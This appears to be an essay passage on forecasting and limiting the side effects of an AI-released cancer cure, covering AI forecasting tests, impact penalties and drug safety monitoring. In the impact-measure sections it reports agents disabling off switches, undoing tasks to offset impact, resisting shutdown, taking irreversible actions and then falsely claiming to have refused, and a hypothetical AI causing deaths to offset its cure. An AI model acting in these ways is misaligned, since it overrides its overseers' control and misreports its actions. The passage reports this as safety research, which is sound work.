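In the most demanding test of this kind, the economist Eva Vivalt gave AI models the plans that researchers had registered before running economics studies, then compared the models' forecasts with the results (*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, 2026). Her main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which report randomised trials.

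She took unusual care to prevent leaks. Each model forecast only results that first appeared after its training data ended, and had no internet access. She searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models whether they remembered any results. They reported remembering none in the final sample, but did recognise some from papers she had already excluded. She also removed the papers each model had forecast best, in case their results had leaked, and the remaining forecasts still beat a simple benchmark. A hidden leak is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding.

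GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the study, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so this would be like missing their average height by about 4 millimetres. But most of the true effects were small, so simple guesses also came fairly close. The table gives average squared errors on the 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers, with each paper counting equally.

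| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.0400 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's error was almost 40% lower than that of the better simple guess. Astra also estimated the size of effects much more accurately than GPT-4 had. When it predicted an effect one unit larger, the real effect was on average 0.86 units larger. For GPT-4, which overestimated effects by a factor of two, the figure would be about half a unit. The two models were tested on different sets of experiments, so not all of the improvement can be credited to better forecasting.

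The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and only GPT-5.1 was clearly overconfident. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. This is direct evidence that AI can sometimes predict the size of an effect within a stated range.

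Vivalt could also get an unusually clear estimate of one kind of error that no forecaster can avoid. A trial with a few hundred participants would give a slightly different result if the researchers happened to recruit other people, and forecasters can't predict this variation. Its typical size is known from standard statistics, so she could subtract it. On the questions where this was possible, Astra's average squared error fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145, which means that nearly two-fifths of its apparent error came from sampling variation in the experiments. The rest could reflect poor reasoning, missing information about the setting, or questions that didn't quite match what the economists later measured.

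The sample probably makes the models look better at forecasting than they are. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 questions, but she could match only about a tenth of them closely enough to published results. She also favoured studies with detailed plans. Forecasts tended to be better when plans were longer, and nobody has written a detailed plan for the arrival of a cancer cure.

### How a cure differs from these tests

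| | Existing tests | The test case |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the answer | Mostly months | Up to several decades |
| Possible outcomes | The organisers list them | The forecaster has to think of them |
| Subject | Ordinary events and small trials | A change to the whole country |
| Earlier examples | Often plentiful | No cure for cancer has ever existed |

Forecasting tournaments give participants ready-made questions, so their scores can't show whether a forecaster would have missed a whole kind of effect without the prompt. For example, someone who reads "Will this hospital close its transfusion service by 2035?" has already learned that income from cancer treatment might support transfusions. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future. There doesn't seem to be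 good evidence yet on whether they choose the important ones.

Questions about a cure are also conditional, because they ask what would happen if one were found. Alexander reports that about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

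An accurate conditional forecast may not show what a cancer cure would cause. Asked whether Medicare will be richer in 2040 if a cure appears in 2030, a forecaster might reason that a world with a cure by then probably also has very capable AI, which would make the whole economy richer. The answer could be yes even if the cure itself made Medicare poorer. To isolate the cure's effect, the forecaster has to compare two worlds that differ only in the cure, and nobody can observe both. According to Alexander, the institute is practising on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can check causal forecasts directly in the game by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on.

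Vivalt's results show that AI can already make some causal forecasts well, but a trial changes much less than a cure would. Giving a few hundred people a grant barely affects prices, wages or laws for everyone else, while a cure for the whole country would change many of them at once. Success with trials is therefore better evidence that AI could predict how individual patients or nurses would respond than that it could predict how Congress, insurers and hospitals would respond to one another.

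Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked an AI system made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. In five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and some sensible reasons, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that many people would not bother to use a preventive spray every day. Its answer also included a warning that nobody counts colds well enough to confirm a halving. Nobody can score the forecast before 2040, and one outcome would reveal little about whether 7% was right. Testing such forecasts would take many questions like this one, and the systems that answered them would be long obsolete by the time the outcomes were known.

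A faster method would be to give an AI only information from before a past breakthrough and ask it what would follow. For example, researchers could have a model with no information from after 1995 forecast the effects of the new HIV drugs, then check whether its forecast mentioned the life insurance investors. Forecasting companies already train their systems on past data in a similar way. The model may have picked up hints of what happened next, so a good result would be convincing only if the researchers checked for leaks as carefully as Vivalt did.

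### How much better could forecasts become?

On an optimistic reading of these results, human failure is weak evidence about what is possible. AI systems went from clearly trailing the best human forecasters to roughly matching them in about a year, partly by reading sources that people had no time to read. Many of the surprises that followed earlier treatments came from facts that somebody already knew, so a forecaster that read everything might have avoided them. Forecasters have also been bad at predicting the limits of AI. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, the leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

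One reason for pessimism is that different forecasters make similar errors. The 160 teams predicted the same families badly, whatever their methods. In Vivalt's study, GPT-5.1 did much worse than the other five models, but those five had nearly equal errors even though some were considerably more capable than others. This similarity could be an early sign of a limit on accuracy, or a coincidence, since there were only 21 papers. A system that matches superforecasters may also be far from perfect. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 analysis found that AI's average Brier score was improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 would reach zero, a perfect score, in a little over six years, which would require every event in the test to be perfectly predictable in advance. The improvement must slow down before then, though nobody knows at what score.

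These readings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the evidence for tight limits on forecast accuracy concerns individual cases, such as one family, one tweet or one person's lifespan. Errors about individuals largely cancel out in a total, as they can in a chaotic system, so better AI could plausibly make forecasts of patients' average journeys or the number of pensioners much more accurate. It would help less with a national outcome that depends on a single decision, such as whether Congress raises the retirement age, because there are no other errors to offset a mistake about that decision.

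## Limiting and correcting effects that were not foreseen

A superintelligence could release a cure for cancer safely without foreseeing all the consequences if somebody kept any unexpected harm small, noticed it early and repaired it. AI researchers have worked mainly on keeping harm small, while drug regulators have decades of experience in noticing harm and responding to it.

### A penalty for changing the world

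An impact measure is a penalty added to an AI agent's goal to discourage changes to the world that its task does not require. Its appeal is that nobody has to list every possible harm in advance. The agent earns a reward for its task and loses some of it for changing other things:

score = task reward − λ × distance from a baseline world

The designer has to choose the baseline, how to measure distance from it, and the weight λ. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for distributing a drug. Using existing pharmacies moves the world 2 units from the baseline, and building a new national network of clinics moves it 9 units. If λ is 1, the pharmacies score 8 and the clinics score 1, so the agent uses the pharmacies. If λ is 6, both plans score below zero, so the agent does nothing.

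In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed penalizing an AI according to how much the world differs from one in which nobody ever turned it on. They hoped the penalty would make even a badly specified goal such as "cure this person's cancer" safe. To measure the difference, they suggested comparing millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing many of them. They would start with a very high penalty weight, λ, and lower it until the AI did something useful, but they warned that one small reduction could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They did not test these theoretical proposals.

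The AI calculates this penalty from its own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a close election partly because he ate apricots. They don't want such accidents to count as impact, because chaos would then make the impact of every action look enormous. But if only predictable changes count, a ward closure that the AI fails to foresee adds nothing to the penalty. With an impact measure, the AI has less need to know which changes are bad, but it must still predict which changes will happen. The penalty would limit unforeseen harm only if plans with small predictable effects also tended to have small unpredictable ones, which is plausible but unproven.

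### Tests in small simulated worlds

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested impact measures in gridworlds, which are simple games played on a few squares. Their measure, relative reachability, counts the situations that an agent could have brought about from the baseline but no longer can:

distance = average over all situations s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

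In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get to situation s and 0 if it can't. Suppose a world has ten possible situations, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, might leave four of them reachable, for a distance of 0.6. Pushing the box sideways might leave nine, for a distance of 0.1. In another version, R can fall between 0 and 1, and is lower for situations that take longer to reach.

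The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. In one game, an agent had to reach a goal without taking a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it. In another, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, and the question was whether it would then leave the vase alone. In the third, it had to move a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. With the version of R that gives partial credit, the results depended on the baseline:

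| Baseline | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the agent's baseline was the starting world, it took the sushi to keep the person from eating it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly. When the baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken in that world.

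*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the latest-action baseline and attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Suppose the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 on three other goals if it did nothing, and 7, 6 and 6 after some action. The changes add up to 5, a quarter of the original total of 20. Multiplying this by the λ of 0.67 used in the tests gives a penalty of about 0.17, compared with a reward of 1 for the agent's task. Gains are penalised as well as losses because an agent that disabled its off switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal.

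The researchers usually chose 30 other goals at random, though as few as five could be enough. The agent passed all five of their tests, including leaving its off switch alone and not returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt. Relative reachability failed those two, but it was tested with the never-acted baseline and a penalty only for losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their design choices, so the result is better evidence for those choices than for their measure.

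These tests reveal little about harm that an agent can't foresee. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test, because disabling the switch had its main effect later. Krakovna and colleagues also gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing, but nobody has a perfect model of American hospitals. The researchers acknowledge that the exact calculation, which compares every pair of situations, is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld.

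### An agent that cancels the cure

The vase that the agent rescues and then breaks has a medical equivalent in Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated page from an online reference work on AI safety. The page describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI cures cancer, then keeps the world's annual number of deaths constant by other means. In the test case, it would have to cause about 600,000 deaths in the first year to offset the American deaths it prevented. *Low impact* lists such "offsetting actions" among several foreseeable difficulties with measuring impact. The LessWrong copy names Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, as the page's creator.

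Exempting everything that follows from a successful cure would also exempt a cure that copied itself until it consumed the biosphere, according to Arbital. Designers could instead exempt only effects they have approved, such as people feeling healthier and the population growing. They would then need to have thought of those effects and decided which were good, which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary. Arbital lists a fall in hospital incomes among the effects that an AI should not try to prevent. That is reasonable for the country, but an AI that followed this rule would do nothing for the man with the blood disease.

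The AI could also list its plan's largest side effects for people to approve. In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant imagines ten checkers who can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, so together they can check 440 items. They would miss a catastrophe that the AI ranked as the 1,000th most worrying item. Another participant would rather train the AI to predict which changes people would object to. The first doubts that anyone could trust those predictions once the AI began to consider unfamiliar plans.

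The latest-action baseline penalizes the agent for each change only once. This prevents offsetting, such as cancelling the cure, but it has a serious drawback, because it also removes the agent's reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the penalty gives it no reason to close it. Similarly, an agent that released a cancer cure would be penalized at once for the ward closures it expected, and preventing them later would not reduce the penalty.

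Penalising only irreversible losses would avoid this. A patient saved by the cure can still die, so saving her makes no situation unreachable and the agent has nothing to offset. In the vase game, an agent using this version of relative reachability left the rescued vase alone, even with the never-acted baseline, but in a separate test with the same baseline, the agent disabled its off switch.

A later proposal would keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stayed complete, so that it would lose more reward by undoing the cure than it would gain. Lindner and colleagues replied that a reward that large could lead the agent to ignore other harm and would give it a reason to resist being shut down. They concluded that offsetting was "still an unsolved problem". Two years later, in *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel still found it hard to define low impact formally.

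More foresight could make an agent with an impact measure less useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that the better an agent predicts the detailed consequences of its actions, the more changes the measure penalises, and the stronger the agent's reason to do nothing. Lowering λ, the weight on the penalty, would let it act, but a λ low enough to let it prevent 600,000 deaths a year would hardly discourage it from closing a few hundred wards. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's message to its users from the penalty. The AI could then describe a cure while having little other effect on the world, and people would decide whether to use it. But the penalty would not cover the effects on hospitals and pensions, because they would all come from the message.

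### Agents that can undo their mistakes

Recent research studies more practical agents, which book travel, manage files and run code, and much of it concerns whether they can undo their actions. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's actions by how well a later action could reverse them. An action with an exact inverse gets full marks. One that the agent can reverse only under certain conditions gets full marks while those conditions hold and zero afterwards. If the agent can only compensate for an action, the score falls by the size of the loss, and an irreversible action scores zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also sorts actions by reversibility, and *SecondChance* (2026) tests how reliably agents recover from errors.

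*AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents take an irreversible action and only then claim to have refused. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight of an impact penalty while the agent is in use, raising it after each failure and lowering it after safe actions. This could work well for an agent that edits thousands of pieces of software, but the country would release a cancer cure only once, so there would be no earlier releases from which to adjust the penalty.

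### How medicine handles unexpected side effects

Drug regulators approve a drug when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks, usually after trials in a few thousand people at most. They have never required complete foresight. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is a 74% chance that none of them will have liver failure from it (0.9999^3,000). If doctors then gave the drug to the 2.1 million Americans diagnosed with cancer each year, it would cause about 210 cases a year.

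*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. Almost a third of them, 71, later had significant safety problems, with 123 such events in total: 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label), and 59 other safety announcements. Half of the affected drugs had been on sale for more than about four years before their first event. Problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval, which a cancer cure would probably receive.

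The study counts what regulators did, not how many people the drugs harmed, so it misses any danger that nobody noticed. It still suggests that medicine can manage with incomplete foresight. Regulators learned of new risks in many drugs, but they usually responded with a warning, and only about one drug in 75 left the market.

The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy for cancer in 2017. In January 2024, it called for a boxed warning on these therapies because a few patients had developed new cancers of the immune system's T cells. The therapies stayed on sale because most recipients were in far greater danger from the cancer they already had.

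Doctors can report any illness they suspect a drug has caused, including ones nobody expected. This works best for rare and striking illnesses, and badly when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed this, because many of their older patients would have had heart attacks anyway.

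A staged release limits how many people a drug harms before anyone notices. If 100,000 people took the drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, about ten would develop it, which might be enough for someone to notice the problem before millions of others took the drug. But a two-year staged release could not reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear.

### Releasing a cure in stages

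In the test case, if a third of patients got the cure in the first year, two-thirds in the second and everyone in the third, about 600,000 people would die waiting. The test case assumes that the drug is safe, so the delay would only give hospitals, insurers and pension funds time to adjust. It would be hard to justify letting people die of cancer, or making them have unnecessary surgery, to keep hospitals solvent.

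It would be better to release the medicine at once and phase out the hospitals' income gradually. The invented hospital that earned 150 a year from cancer care had a deficit of 60 in its first year without that income, and of 10 once it had cut its costs. A government could give it 60 in the first year, 35 in the second and 10 in the third. The total of 105 is less than insurers had been paying it in a single year for cancer care. The managers would have three years to find other work or persuade the county to pay for the transfusion service.

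The government could compensate hospitals without predicting which ones would close. It could base the first payment on each hospital's actual loss of income, then reduce the payments on a fixed schedule so that managers still had a reason to cut costs. Congress could also forbid hospitals to close a service until a replacement had opened. New York City closed its hospital beds for tuberculosis without first opening a replacement.

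Monitoring would have to cover more than the drug. A health department could track how far patients travel for transfusions and how many appointments they miss, and step in when either rises. It would also need a way for people to report problems that nobody had thought to measure, like the reporting systems drug regulators have. If the man with the blood disease could report his two-hour drive, officials could help him even if no forecast had included transfusions.

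### Can correction keep up?

The strongest objection is that side effects may accumulate faster than anyone can correct them. *Lenses of Control* defends a theory that advanced AI will eventually destroy all biological life, even if its designers give it good goals. According to the theory, small errors produce variations among an AI's many parts, and the variations that help the machinery grow tend to survive, much as in evolution. The disputed premise is that suppressing these variations would take more control than is available to "any system of any type", because a control system can watch only some of its parts some of the time, whereas evolution acts on all of them constantly.

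The post also describes a feedback loop that could apply to a cure. Side effects change the environment, which puts the AI in situations it wasn't built for, so it makes more errors and causes more side effects. The AI could never work out all of these effects in advance, because a model of the whole world would have to include the AI itself.

The main reply is that errors need not compound. Engineers run very complicated systems with few failures, and a more intelligent system could do better by adding backups and staying well within its limits. *Lenses of Control* answers that engineers succeed at narrow tasks, such as preventing plane crashes, but seldom try to control a technology's wider effects.

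In a simple model, each year 100 new problems arise, each unsolved problem causes 0.2 more, and institutions solve 70% of the unsolved problems. The backlog settles at 200, where 140 new problems appear each year and institutions solve 140. If each unsolved problem instead caused 0.8 more, the backlog would grow without limit. In this model, the premise is roughly that sufficiently advanced AI always causes problems faster than any system could solve them. The post gives reasons to expect this but no measurements, and a general proof would have to rule out every possible way of limiting the spread of errors.

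The premise is much less plausible for a single cure. A pill does not learn, copy itself or compete to survive, and most of the disruption to hospitals would come in the first few years. Correction can be late and expensive, as it was when tuberculosis returned, but New York did eventually control the epidemic. The objection is more serious if a superintelligence releases many powerful technologies quickly. New problems would then arrive faster, but legislatures and hospital boards might not solve them any faster. *Limits to Control*, a LessWrong page on the same theory, also defines safety narrowly, as conditions in which humans can survive. Even if correction could prevent extinction, it might still leave many people worse off.

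### Which effects could be reversed

The categories in *POLAR* were designed for software agents, but they also fit the effects of a cure.

| How far people could undo it | Example from the test case |
|---|---|
| Completely | A payment rule that gives rural hospitals too little money |
| Only for a limited time | The closure of a cancer ward, while its nurses still live nearby |
| Only by compensating people | A nurse sells her house at a loss after the cancer centre closes |
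| Not at all | A patient dies after missing transfusions |

Institutions could reverse many of the financial effects, though not always quickly. Congress can change a payment rule in one session, but would find it much harder to take back pensions from people who had already retired. Skills in oncology would be lost gradually. If doctors stopped training in it and some patients later needed it, hospitals could bring back retired specialists for a few years, but after a generation they would have to train new ones almost from scratch.

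An effect can also be irreversible without being harmful. A cure would save millions of people who would otherwise have died, and everyone would know that a cure was possible. Nobody would want to undo either effect, so planners should worry most about effects that are both harmful and permanent. The most urgent of these are interruptions to other patients' care. A government that could afford only one precaution should probably keep transfusion services running, even if it did not know which were in danger.
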